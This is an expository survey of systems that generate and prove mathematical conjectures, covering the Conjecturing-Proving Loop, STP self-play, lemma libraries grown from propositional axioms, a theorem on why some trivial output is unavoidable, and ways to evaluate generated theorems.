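Training on a proved theorem changes the model's weights, so the model can use what it learned without the text in its prompt. But a single theorem has hardly any effect. Training takes thousands or millions of examples and a lot of computation, and a model that trains on new material can forget old skills.

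### The Conjecturing-Proving Loop

In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, Kasaura, Onda and colleagues describe the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, which reuses theorems both as text and as lemmas. It starts from a short Lean file of definitions, the initial library, and repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads the whole library and writes new statements. The prompt tells it that they need not be true.
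2. Lean drops statements that don't compile, and `exact?` drops duplicates, as in LeanConjecturer.
3. For each remaining statement, the model reads the library again and writes a proof. If Lean rejects the proof, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to 16 times. It can also give up if it judges the statement unprovable.
4. The program adds each proved theorem to the library, together with its proof.

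The loop has no interestingness score, so it keeps everything it proves.

To test whether the loop could find results that mathematicians value, the researchers needed a topic that Mathlib lacked but journals had covered. They chose three kinds of nearly open sets and hid their usual names, so that the model could not look up the topic in its memory. This is the definition of an α-open set:

```lean
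def P2 (A : Set X) : Prop :=
  A ⊆ interior (closure (interior A))
```

Every open set is α-open. The open interval from −1 to 1 with the points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on removed is also α-open, but it is not open, because it contains 0 and the removed points get arbitrarily close to 0.

The target was Olav Njåstad's 1965 theorem that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open. The corresponding claim about semi-open sets is false. For example, the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] are both semi-open on the real line, but their intersection is the single point 1, which is not.

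### Stating first and proving second

A simpler loop would have the model write each statement together with its proof. Kasaura and colleagues argue that this favours easy theorems. Let s(T) be the probability that the model writes statement T, and r(T) the probability that one attempt to prove it succeeds. The simple loop produces T with a probability proportional to

s(T) · r(T)

If the system fixes the statement first and then makes up to N attempts to prove it, the probability is proportional to

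s(T) · (1 − (1 − r(T))ᴺ)

Suppose the model writes equal numbers of easy statements (r = 0.9) and hard ones (r = 0.02). The simple loop proves 45 easy theorems for every hard one. With 16 attempts per statement, a hard statement has a 28% chance of being proved, and the ratio falls below 4 to 1.

The extra attempts use up the budget, so the separated loop proves fewer theorems overall. On average it makes (1 − (1 − r)ᴺ) / r attempts per statement, which is 1.1 for an easy statement and 13.8 for a hard one. With 1,000 attempts, the example gives these totals:

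| Loop | Statements tried | Easy theorems | Hard theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and proof together | 1,000 | 450 | 10 |
| Statement first | 134 | 67 | 19 |

False statements reduce the separated loop's advantage, because each uses all 16 attempts unless the prover stops early. If easy, hard and false statements were equally common, 1,000 attempts would yield about nine hard theorems with the separated loop and seven with the simple one.

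The experiment agreed with the argument. The researchers ran each loop 20 times with OpenAI's o3 and stopped each run after 14 million tokens.

| Loop | Theorems per run | Runs that found the α-open theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and proof together | 328 | 0 of 20 |
| Statement first | 106 | 5 of 20 |

If the two loops were equally good, luck would produce a difference this large in favour of the separated loop 2.4% of the time, or 4.7% counting differences in either direction. The result also concerns only one target theorem, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. Proof lengths give stronger evidence. The separated loop produced longer proofs, even in a version of the experiment where neither loop saw earlier theorems.

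### What earlier proofs add

To measure the effect of the library, Kasaura and colleagues had o3 try again to prove all 2,123 theorems from the separated loop. It proved 99% of them with the library as it stood when the loop first proved each theorem, and 91% with only the definitions.

With only the definitions in its prompt, o3 failed to prove the α-open theorem in all 80 tries. Given the libraries from the five successful runs, which held 49 theorems on average when the loop found this theorem, it succeeded in seven of 80. When the researchers asked for a proof in English, o3 wrongly called the theorem false in all 16 tries.

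The printed proof cites none of the earlier generated theorems. The library seems to have helped by providing worked examples of how to handle interiors and closures. The proof's main step uses the definition of closure twice. Suppose y lies in the interior of the closure of the interior of A, and likewise for B. Then any open set V around y contains a point a that is in both the interior of A and the closure of the interior of B. The intersection of V with the interior of A is an open set around a, so it contains a point of the interior of B. So V contains a point in the interiors of both sets.

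The seven successes probably overstate the effect, because all five libraries came from runs that had already found the theorem. The effect also depends on the model. The researchers kept using o3 because GPT-5 was too strong for their test from the start.

### Training on generated theorems

Minimo, a 2024 agent that learns to pose and prove problems at the same time, began with a randomly initialised model and the axioms of a subject. Its developers tried it on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. A program restricted what the model could write, so every conjecture was well-formed. If a search failed to prove its target, Minimo relabelled the search with statements proved along the way and trained on it.

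Minimo aimed for hard but provable theorems, and these can be useless. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (Kasriel, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added a usefulness test to Minimo's training. The test scores a theorem by how often later proofs reuse it and how much it raises the chance of proving other statements. The paper reports that the resulting model generates many theorems that are useful by this measure and according to a language-model judge.

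Minimo worked in small formal systems with a limited set of proof steps. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained a model in the same spirit on full Lean. The usual method at the time was expert iteration, in which a model attempts a fixed set of problems, trains on its correct proofs and tries again. Progress stalls once only hard problems remain. In an experiment with Isabelle, another proof assistant, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at such problems succeeded, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. STP, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, writes its own problems at a level where the prover sometimes succeeds. Each round has four steps:

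1. The model reads a proved theorem, its proof and one lemma that the proof uses, and writes a related conjecture.
2. It makes 32 attempts to prove each conjecture, and 32 at each unproved problem in the fixed set.
3. It trains as a prover on the correct proofs, except those of statements that it proves at least half the time.
4. It trains as a conjecturer on the conjectures that it proved in one to eight of the 32 attempts.

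A conjecture earns no reward if the prover finds no proofs in 32 attempts, because it may be false, or if it finds nine or more, because the conjecture is too easy. The rule is noisy near the lower limit because a conjecture that the prover solves 2% of the time still has a 48% chance of getting at least one proof.

Rewarding difficulty alone would encourage needlessly complicated statements, so Dong and Ma also discard the 20% of remaining conjectures with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length. They count only proofs that use the given lemma, which keeps each conjecture connected to its seed. They also weight the selected conjectures so that their mix of topics resembles that of the unproved problems, because the conjecturer could otherwise learn to favor whichever topic earned the most reward.

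Over 48 rounds, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of the problems in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 formal statements, up from a previous best of 13.2%. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved problems by hand and found 13 unprovable, often because an assumption was missing. They estimate that a perfect prover would solve between 39% and 69% of the collection.

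Adding the generated conjectures to the solved LeanWorkbook problems in the final model's training data raised its scores on two standard benchmarks by two to three percentage points. By contrast, the LeanConjecturer project's prover, which trained on a fixed set of conjectures, learned to prove hardly any new ones. Training seems to work much better if the problems change along with the prover.

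STP was designed to produce a better prover, and its conjectures reflect that. One from the last round is that if n is greater than 1, dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma call the statement unusual and don't expect it to appear in any dataset. It may still be good practice for a model, and someone judging conjectures only by prover scores would have no reason to discard it.

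### Growing a library from axioms

Language models bring a great deal of human mathematics into every run, which makes it hard to tell what the loop itself contributes. Ota and colleagues removed that knowledge by starting from three axioms of propositional logic:

- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. A small neural network, not trained on human text, builds each proof on a stack. Each step either adds an axiom to the stack or applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. Whenever a single formula is left, the steps so far are a proof of it, even if it was not the goal. The program saves that formula as a future goal and trains the network on the steps, so the network also learns from failed attempts.

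Each attempt has at most seven steps, enough for four axioms and three uses of modus ponens. Lemmas allow longer proofs, because adding one to the stack takes a single step however long its proof is. A proof that combines four lemmas with seven-step proofs has 4 × 7 + 3 = 31 basic steps. If such theorems become lemmas in turn, the next generation of proofs can have 4 × 31 + 3 = 127 basic steps.

Lemmas also make the search harder. With only the three axioms, there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to choose four formulas for the stack. With the 38 lemmas of the final library as well, there are 41⁴, or about 2.8 million. The program therefore has to be selective. It first removes special cases, so A → A makes (A → B) → (A → B) unnecessary. It then prefers theorems that it has found but cannot reliably prove again. If it set a theorem as a goal n times and proved it m times, its estimate of the chance of success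 is

(m + 1) / (n + 2)

A theorem with no successes in 98 tries has an estimated success rate of 1%. After only one try, which failed, the estimate is 33%, so one unlucky attempt doesn't make a theorem look hard.

The program's tens of thousands of theorems included nine of 30 problems based on a logic textbook. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort solved about seven of them, with one attempt at each. Ota and colleagues then put the 38 lemmas into the prompts, and the success rates of GPT-4o and all the GPT-5 versions improved. For instance, GPT-5 had failed to prove A → (¬A → B). It succeeded with the help of two lemmas:

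- ¬A → (A → B)
- (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

The first is the goal with its two assumptions swapped. The second looks pointless to a human reader, and a judge would probably have discarded it. With 30 problems and one attempt each, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The experiment also compared using these 38 lemmas with using none, so it doesn't show that the selection rule works better than choosing lemmas at random.

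*Direct cognition problem* (Gromov and Evdokimov, 2026) starts from the same axioms and rule, but its program has no goals and uses no language model. It derives consequences forward and records which stored proofs share an intermediate result. From the 17,202 statements in the main run, it chose ten reusable lemmas. Citing them in 30 proofs from outside the run, which had 412 steps in total, saved 90 steps, or 63 after subtracting the 27 steps needed to prove the lemmas.

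An older generator that also works without goals did better, producing 22 lemmas under the same selection rule. The lemmas saved 128 steps, or 100 after subtracting the steps in their own proofs. Useful lemmas can evidently be generated without a language model or a target, although the number of steps saved is a narrower measure than the one Ota and colleagues used. Shortening an existing proof is easier than helping a prover find one.

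In a larger experiment, Gromov and Evdokimov tested whether to use a run's own history to decide what to reuse. They started from a library of 2,708 statements and counted how many of 963 Metamath theorems each version reached. The table gives averages over 16 starting points for four of the five versions.

| Lemmas added to the common library | Theorems covered at the start | New theorems after 60 seconds of search |
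|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 1.31 |
| Fixed set of 12 | 29.0 | 1.59 |
| 12 chosen from the run's history | 27.9 | 1.66 |
| Whole catalogue of 201 | 44.0 | 1.56 |

Choosing by history had no detectable advantage over the fixed set. The whole catalogue gave a large head start but did not speed up growth afterwards. All the gains were below two theorems, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

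### Feeding back only the result of a proof attempt

A system can also learn from whether a proof succeeded, without reusing the theorem. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, by Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, applies this idea to the history of homology. Their data describe surfaces built from triangles. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and triangles, V − E + F is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a torus, the surface of a ring. Homology explains the difference with three numbers:

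V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂

For these surfaces, b₀ and b₂ are both 1, and b₁ is twice the number of holes. The sphere gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and the torus 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

One agent fits formulas to the data and combines them into a statement, which a prover then tries to prove. A proof gives the first agent its largest reward and ends the game, which otherwise stops after 50 statements. A second, "skeptical" agent earns its reward by preventing proofs, which it does by changing which surfaces the first agent focuses on. Over many games, the first agent learns which kinds of formulas lead to provable statements.

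The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Statements that use b₁ | Proved statements that use V − E + F or b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for proofs | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No skeptical agent | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Formula fitting only | 0% | 0% |

The reward for proofs hardly changed how often the system found V − E + F (2.47% of statements with the reward, 2.44% without). It made a clear difference for b₁, which mathematicians originally developed to explain why V − E + F varies. But the researchers helped the system a good deal by supplying the ranks and nullities of the matrices that describe each surface. These are standard quantities from linear algebra, and b₁ is one of the nullities minus one of the ranks.

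Aggarwal and colleagues also gave language models sphere and torus data and asked for an interesting formula. With six prompts that didn't give away the answer, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of 60 tries and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. With a strong hint about invariants of shape, Fable succeeded in all ten tries and Astra in one. Astra found formulas that were true of every row but did not connect them to topology. These models had learned about homology in training, so a model can know a concept and still not think of it when it fits the data.

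### Drift and growing hypotheses

The easiest way to get a new theorem from an old one is to change it slightly, and over many rounds the changes add up. A run might produce this sequence:

- Round 1: The union of two semi-open sets is semi-open.
- Round 2: The union of three semi-open sets is semi-open.
- Round 3: If A, B and C are semi-open and D is open, then A ∪ B ∪ C ∪ D is semi-open.
- Round 4: If D is also not empty, then A ∪ B ∪ C ∪ D is semi-open and not empty.

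Feeding proved theorems back into the next round can produce a series of variants of existing theorems. Each is true but differs enough from the previous one that a search for a single matching theorem may find no match. This has happened in the Lean project *Automated Theory Construction*, which adds each verified result to one growing file and turns failed attempts into new problems. According to its developer's *Progress Update* (2026), the loop has a strong bias towards transformed versions of existing theorems, including generalisations and technical lemmas.

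Hypotheses tend to accumulate because adding one never makes a true theorem false, so it is a safe way to write a new provable statement. One of STP's conjectures is that a + a/4 + a/16 + … = a / (1 − 1/4) whenever 0 < a ≤ 1, but the condition is unnecessary because the formula holds for every real number a. If this theorem became a seed, the theorems generated from it would probably inherit the condition and add others. A theorem that starts with two hypotheses and gains one per round would have 17 after 15 rounds.

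A run can counter this by deleting each hypothesis in turn and trying to prove the shorter statement, which takes one extra proof search per hypothesis. Pruning by the proof/statement ratio also helps, because extra hypotheses lower the ratio. If a theorem has a 20-token statement and a 100-token proof, adding five hypotheses of eight tokens each lowers its ratio from 5 to 1.7. The vacuity test has to run again in every round, since a new hypothesis may contradict one added in an earlier round.

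### A full context window

The Conjecturing-Proving Loop sends its whole library to the model at every step. If a theorem and its proof take 300 tokens, a library of 100 theorems adds 30,000 tokens to each call, and a library of 1,000 adds 300,000. With 1,000 theorems, a statement that needs 16 proof attempts would use 4.8 million tokens for the library alone. Even if the library were sent only once per new theorem, the total would grow with the square of the library's size, from about 1.5 million tokens over the first 100 theorems to 150 million over the first 1,000.

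In the experiments on α-open sets, the loop used about 132,000 tokens per theorem with the library in the prompt, compared with about 9,700 with only the definitions. The library explains only part of this difference, because the definitions-only runs counted duplicate theorems and covered only the first round, where theorems are probably easier.

The obvious remedy is to send only part of the library. It may be best to send a few relevant theorems with their proofs and leave the others in the Lean file, where the prover can still search for them. Sending every statement without its proof would save the most space, but the proof of the α-open theorem suggests that the earlier proofs were what helped. Gromov and Evdokimov do something similar without a language model. Their program keeps at most 128 derived statements active as premises in the larger experiment and retires unused ones, but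 it stores every proof.

Training avoids the limit on prompt length, but after many rounds STP's prover can lose skills it started with, because it is trained on proofs from only the last three rounds. Dong and Ma therefore periodically go back to the original model and retrain it on all the correct proofs so far.

### Results that the developer cannot follow

*automated theory construction with llms* (2026) describes a run of Automated Theory Construction on provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. The run started from a small set of axioms and four seed statements. After each success, a prompt asked the model for more general statements, converses and cases where a result stops holding. The developer is not a specialist in the subject, does not fully understand the mathematics behind it and has asked experts for feedback. As the workflow became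 more automatic, the developer sometimes lost track of what was happening in the output.

The project addresses this with a periodic session that tries to organise the results. Whenever the file has gained a set number of lemmas, the system looks for one main theorem that would connect existing results, though it may propose none. If it proves the theorem, it generates five new problems from it. The system also gives high priority to problems that connect groups of theorems and low priority to cosmetic variants. A fixed core file defines the subject and keeps the run from moving too far from it.

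The project also drops any problem after two failed attempts. This saves computation but brings back the bias towards easy theorems that the Conjecturing-Proving Loop was designed to reduce. If the prover has a 2% chance of proving a statement on each attempt, it has a 4% chance of proving it within two attempts and a 28% chance within 16. *Progress Update* does not compare runs with and without these measures, so their effect on drift is unknown.

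## Why some worthless theorems cannot be avoided

The filters described so far remove worthless theorems after a generator has written them. Even a generator that has learned what mathematicians value may be unable to avoid writing worthless theorems without also missing valuable ones. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model, a generator that writes only finitely many worthless theorems will, in the worst case, find only finitely many of the valuable ones that the literature leaves out.

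### Generating without identifying

The model builds on language generation in the limit, a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). A language here is any infinite set of strings, which can be sentences or whole numbers. An adversary picks a secret language from a list that both players know. It names the members one at a time, in any order, and must eventually name them all. After each one, the generator tries to output a member that the adversary has not yet named. The generator wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

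Suppose the list contains the set of all positive whole numbers and, for every n, the set Lₙ of all odd numbers plus the first n even numbers. A player who had to identify the secret language would lose. The adversary names members of L₁ until the player guesses L₁, then adds the next even number and names members of L₂ until the player guesses L₂, and so on. If the player never guesses some Lₙ, the adversary names members of Lₙ forever, and the player is never right. Otherwise, the adversary ends up naming every positive whole number while the player keeps changing its guess. A generator can win by naming odd numbers, which belong to every language on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win for every list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

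However, a generator can win without producing much of the language. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* that if the secret language is all positive whole numbers, a generator that outputs only powers of 10 is never wrong. But it produces only seven of the first million members.

### Valid, valuable and recorded statements

Li and colleagues represent mathematics as one language inside another. The outer language contains all valid statements, those that a perfect proof checker accepts. The inner one contains the valuable statements, those worth recording. They treat the valuable statements as an unknown set from a known list of candidate sets, without defining value.

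The adversary plays the part of the literature. It names valuable statements one at a time, but it may leave some out forever. The share that it eventually names is the recorded fraction, α. In each round, the generator reads one more recorded statement, may test finitely many statements with the checker, and outputs something new. There are three kinds of output:

| Output | Accepted by the checker? | Worth recording? |
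|---|---|---|
| False | No | No |
| Trivial | Yes | No |
| Valuable | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues wrote a short script that produced and verified this trivial statement:

Γ(½)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)

The statement combines the gamma function, Euler's identity, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function, but it reduces to 1 + 1 = 2 because the first term equals 1, each of the three factors in the second term equals 1, and the right-hand side equals 2.

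Coverage measures how much of the valuable set a generator reaches. Put all statements in a fixed order, for example by length, and count how many of the first N valuable ones the generator ever outputs:

coverage = lim inf (number of the first N valuable statements that the generator outputs) / N, as N → ∞

The lim inf is the lowest level the fraction keeps returning to as N grows. The generator that outputs only powers of 10 has coverage 0. An output in round 1 trillion counts as much as one in round 1.

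### The checker does not help to identify value

Li and colleagues first ask when a generator that outputs a set of statements each round can eventually produce exactly the unseen valuable statements. The answer depends on a condition Dana Angluin published in 1980. Every candidate set must have a finite subset, called a tell-tale, that no smaller candidate inside that set fully contains. The example list fails this condition because any finite set of whole numbers also fits inside some Lₙ.

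A generator with a perfect checker still needs Angluin's condition. Suppose two candidate sets of valuable statements lie inside the same set of valid ones. The checker gives the same result on any statement whichever candidate is correct, so we could replace it with a fixed table of results. The generator would then have no checker, and without one it needs Angluin's condition. The checker can only help the generator find out which statements are valid.

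Examples of worthless theorems would help. Li and colleagues cite a proof that a generator can reach this goal for every countable list if it also receives a stream of everything outside the valuable set. The checker rules out only false statements, so a record of the valid theorems that Mathlib's reviewers rejected as not worth having would provide information that no improvement to Lean could.

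### What the checker does provide

A less demanding goal is to generate every unseen valuable statement and nothing false, while allowing trivia. A generator with a checker can easily do this by outputting every valid statement not yet in the literature. This method resembles the British Museum algorithm of 1957, and it produces infinitely many trivial statements if infinitely many valid statements are worthless.

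Without a checker, the goal can be impossible. Suppose that in the example list, either all positive whole numbers are valuable, or only the members of Lₙ are valuable and the remaining even numbers are false. Any finite set of examples fits both cases if n is large enough. To include every valuable statement in the first case, the generator has to output infinitely many even numbers that are false in the second. The adversary can repeat this with ever larger n, so the generator never stops failing. With a checker, the generator can avoid this by testing whether the large even numbers are valid.

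### Why finitely many trivia are not enough

The main theorem concerns a generator that outputs one statement per round. Li and colleagues prove it with a family of two candidate sets. In their example for a recorded fraction of 60%, all whole numbers from 0 upwards are valid, and the valuable ones are either all the even numbers or only those that end in 2, 6 or 8. The literature contains exactly the numbers that end in 2, 6 or 8.

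If all even numbers are valuable, the literature records the 60% that end in 2, 6 or 8, and those ending in 0 or 4 are valuable theorems that nobody has written down. If only numbers ending in 2, 6 or 8 are valuable, the literature records everything of value, and those ending in 0 or 4 are trivia. The generator receives the same literature in both cases and the checker accepts every number, so neither can distinguish the two cases.

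The adversary can keep the generator from reaching more than half of the recorded numbers first. In most rounds, it names the smallest unused number ending in 2, 6 or 8. The generator can output only one number in reply, so the two split any initial stretch about evenly. The adversary must eventually name the numbers the generator took, too, but it does so only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which are too rare to change the shares.

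Now suppose that a generator outputs only finitely many trivia whichever set is valuable. If the smaller set is valuable, the generator outputs only finitely many numbers ending in 0 or 4. If all even numbers are valuable, it reads the same literature and so gives the same outputs, which again include only finitely many such numbers. Its coverage is then at most half of the recorded 60%, or 30%. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, had already built a generator that guarantees half of the recorded fraction for every countable list, so the limit is exact.

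A generator that accepts infinitely many trivia can do better. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it outputs the smallest unused even number, whatever its last digit. Li and colleagues call these rounds sweeps. In all other rounds, it outputs the smallest unused number ending in 2, 6 or 8. The first nine rounds go as follows:

| Round | Literature | Generator | Sweep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
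| 2 | 6 | 8 | |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 18 | 22 | |
| 6 | 26 | 28 | |
| 7 | 32 | 36 | |
| 8 | 16 | 38 | |
| 9 | 42 | 10 | Yes |

The sweeps eventually reach every number ending in 0 or 4. For example, there are 500 even numbers below 1,000, and each sweep outputs the smallest one left, so the generator reaches 1,000 within 501 sweeps. If all even numbers are valuable, its coverage is the unrecorded 40% plus half of the recorded 60%, or 70%. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary always takes the other half of the recorded numbers first.

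In general, the limits are α/2 with finitely many trivia and 1 − α/2 with infinitely many:

| Recorded fraction | Coverage with finitely many trivia | Coverage with infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 45% | 55% |

These figures understate the difference, because coverage includes theorems that the literature eventually records anyway. In the 60% example, the generator with finitely many trivia adds almost nothing beyond what the literature would record, while the sweeping generator adds all of the missing 40%.

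### How rare the trivia can be

Only the sweeps can produce trivia, and they happen only in square-numbered rounds. The generator therefore outputs at most 1,000 trivia in its first million outputs, or 0.1%, and the share keeps falling. Sweeping only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would cut that maximum to 20 and eventually give the same coverage. Li and colleagues show that the higher coverage is reached whenever the number of sweeps grows without limit, however slowly, while any fixed number gives the lower coverage.

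The generator rarely produces trivia, but it is slow to discover unrecorded theorems because it finds them only during sweeps. If all even numbers are valuable, the first million outputs contain about 1,000 theorems that will never appear in the literature and 999,000 that will. The first 10,000 valuable statements include 4,000 unrecorded ones, and reaching them all takes about 4,000 sweeps, or 16 million rounds. Reaching all the unrecorded theorems among the first million valuable statements takes about 160 billion rounds.

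In Li and colleagues' simulations, coverage also approached its limit slowly. With a recorded fraction of one third, the sweeping generator needed 45 million rounds to cover 83.2% of the first 10,000 valuable statements, close to its limit of 83.3%. A generator without sweeps stayed at about 17%.

Sweeping more often speeds up the discovery of valuable theorems but risks producing just as many trivial ones. In this example, each sweep for a number ending in 0 or 4 finds an unrecorded theorem if the larger set is valuable and produces a trivial one if it is not.

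### How much depends on the worst case

The literature doesn't choose which theorems to record based on what a generator is about to write. Cai and colleagues show how much this assumption matters when the literature eventually records everything. A generator that follows fixed rules can guarantee coverage of only one half, because an adversary who chooses the order in which theorems are recorded can react to it. If the generator makes random choices and the adversary has to fix the order in advance, the best guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

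With a slower literature, the generator in the 60% example could therefore cover more than 30%. But the part of the proof about numbers ending in 0 or 4 doesn't depend on the order in which the literature names its statements. With finitely many trivia, the generator's coverage could rise to at most 60%, and it would still find almost none of the unrecorded theorems.

The choice of two candidate sets matters more. If an expert called the number 0 worthless, the generator would know the smaller set is the valuable one and could stop sweeping. If the expert called it valuable, every even number would be a safe output. The game allows no such judgments. Longer lists of candidate sets would need more judgments, and Li and colleagues cite a result that finitely many of them don't enlarge the class of lists for which a generator can succeed. Still, mathematicians can judge theorems while a real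 system runs, which gives it information that the generator in the game lacks.

The exact limits may differ for other lists of candidates. Li and colleagues' sweeping method always covers at least the unrecorded share, if that share is well defined. In the example, that would be 40% rather than 70%. In one structured family, taken from a compression model of mathematics, a generator that is shown every valuable statement can learn to produce the rest without any trivia. The theorem therefore shows that trivia are unavoidable for some possible sets of valuable mathematics, but nobody knows whether the real set is one of them.

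In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) also found collections of languages for which no generator can succeed with only finitely many mistakes, but one can succeed with infinitely many mistakes whose share of the output tends to zero. Their collections are uncountable, so the result doesn't apply directly to the lists used here. They also point out that a generator can keep its error rate low by repeating correct outputs, so a low share of trivia doesn't by itself show that a generator is good.

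Published proofs in this field can contain mistakes. While building GenLimitLib, Li and Zhang found a gap in a published proof about how quickly a generator can start to succeed. They repaired it without changing the theorem.

### What this means for a real filter

The theorem can't be used to set a threshold. In a run that produces 10,000 theorems, one filter might let through 10 trivial theorems and another 9,000. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these filters, because both numbers are finite. It also gives no information about coverage after a finite run, because any finite number of theorems covers 0% of an infinite set.

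The theorem gives a reason to keep exploring. A score fitted to what people have already singled out, such as Gangloff's, can favour candidates that resemble the recorded literature. A run that used only such a score would behave much like the generator without sweeps. Reserving some proof attempts for low-scoring or randomly chosen candidates serves the same purpose as the sweeps. The theorem supports reserving some attempts, but how many depends on how often such candidates turn out to be valuable, which an operator has to measure.

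Li and colleagues tell people who build provers that a pipeline certifying 100,000 mostly shallow statements a day isn't necessarily faulty, and that builders should aim to make trivia a negligible share of the output rather than eliminate them. The theorem supports the second point better than the first. Their sweeping generator would produce at most 316 trivia in its first 100,000 outputs, or about 0.3%, so the theorem doesn't justify a pipeline whose output is almost all trivial.

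They also recommend keeping two collections: an archive of everything the system proves, and a filtered selection for readers. A filter that lets only finitely many trivia into the selection faces the same 30% limit as a generator that writes only finitely many. The archive avoids this limit, but a valuable theorem counts towards coverage even if it is unread among thousands of others, so the archive is useful only if someone can search it or score it again later.

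According to Li and colleagues, a stronger checker or a richer logic would not remove the need for trivia, because their proof already assumes that the generator knows exactly which statements are valid. The limits also apply to systems that train on their own certified output, since the proof covers every fixed rule for choosing the next statement. The achievable coverage is less certain in practice, because the generators in the proofs can use any rule, including ones that no computer could carry out. Li and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for generators with limited computing power.

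## Judging the output of a run

After a run, operators commonly use five tests to judge whether the checked theorems it produced were worth the compute.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery of theorems hidden from the system | The generator can reach results that people value | Whether its other theorems have any value |
| Help in proving other theorems | The theorems are useful to a prover | Whether a mathematician would want them |
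| Comparison with human-written libraries | The code resembles code that people maintain | Whether the theorems are interesting |
| Expert reading | Specialists value the theorems they read | Much about the theorems they didn't read |
| Acceptance into a library | Maintainers are willing to look after the theorem | Whether it is new, or whether rejected ones are worthless |

### Rediscovery and shorter proofs

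*ATG* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark that tests both rediscovery and usefulness. It uses about 2,000 propositional logic theorems from Metamath's main library, which has about 38,000 theorems. A theorem's depth is the length of the longest chain of citations from it back to the axioms. Theorems up to a chosen depth form a library for the generator to rediscover, and deeper ones serve as problems. The generator starts from the axioms and writes theorems that should make the problems easier to prove.

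The main score is the average proof reduction. If D is the average length of the problems' shortest proofs, then

reduction = D(axioms) − D(axioms and generated theorems) − number of generated theorems

In one example, a generated rule that derives "A implies B" from "not A" cuts the proof of another theorem from seven steps to four. Lin and colleagues also report precision, the share of generated theorems that already appear in Metamath's library. The table gives their results on 88 test problems.

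| Method | Theorems generated | Average proof reduction | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 407 | 33 | 0% |
| Tree search | 22,585 | 456 | 0% |
| Tree search guided by trained networks | 30,184 | 483 | 1.2% |
| Statistical method that uses the human library | 504 | 532 | 44% |

The theorems drawn from the human library shortened proofs more than those from the guided search, with one-sixtieth as many theorems. The published scores can't include the last term of the formula as printed, because the guided search would then have had to shorten the average proof by about 30,700 steps and the human theorems by only about 1,000. The scores therefore probably don't penalize adding too many theorems to the library.

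The guided search found some standard results, such as the rule that A, "A implies B" and "B implies C" together give C, which Metamath lists as `mp2b`. But about 29,800 of its theorems match nothing in Metamath, and all of them count as failures in the precision score, whether they are worthless or new. Measuring usefulness doesn't separate them much better, because every generated theorem helped with at least one problem and 76% helped with only one or two.

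Training on the generated theorems raised the share of test theorems proved by Holophrasm, an older prover, from 20.5% to 23.8%, and by GPT-f, a stronger one, from 30.9% to 33.5%. Like STP's benchmark gains, these increases are evidence that the generated theorems are good practice material.

Hiding a theorem from a current language model is much harder, because the model was probably trained on the library. Kasaura and colleagues hid the usual names of their concepts, and Long and colleagues gave their system older papers and asked it to reconstruct later results. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted how many items on a textbook list their system found, and Ota and colleagues tested whether a prover did better with the new lemmas in its prompt. These measures have no common scale, so nobody can use the published numbers to rank the systems.

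### Comparing generated code with Mathlib

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Safal Aryal compared Mathlib with the library of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026. Aryal analysed the text of all 524 projects in OpenAI's library but compiled only 96, chosen at random, because the full 26 million lines wouldn't fit in a laptop's memory. Those 96 projects contain about 36,000 theorems. Aryal also measured three smaller AI-written collections and some human research projects, each of which formalizes one result.

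Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's source code to measure how unusual a text is compared with Mathlib. The model predicts each token from the four before it. As with the surprise score, a token with probability p scores −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/32 gives 5 bits and one of 1/128 gives 7.

| Text | Average cost per token |
|---|---|
| Mathlib files that the model had not seen | 5.15 bits |
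| Human research projects | 6.67 bits |
| OpenAI's library | 7.00 bits |

OpenAI's text scores higher on this measure in all 17 areas of mathematics that Aryal could compare, so the choice of subjects doesn't explain the gap. But names account for 76% of the gap, so the measure mostly detects unfamiliar naming. The human research projects are also much closer to OpenAI's library than to Mathlib.

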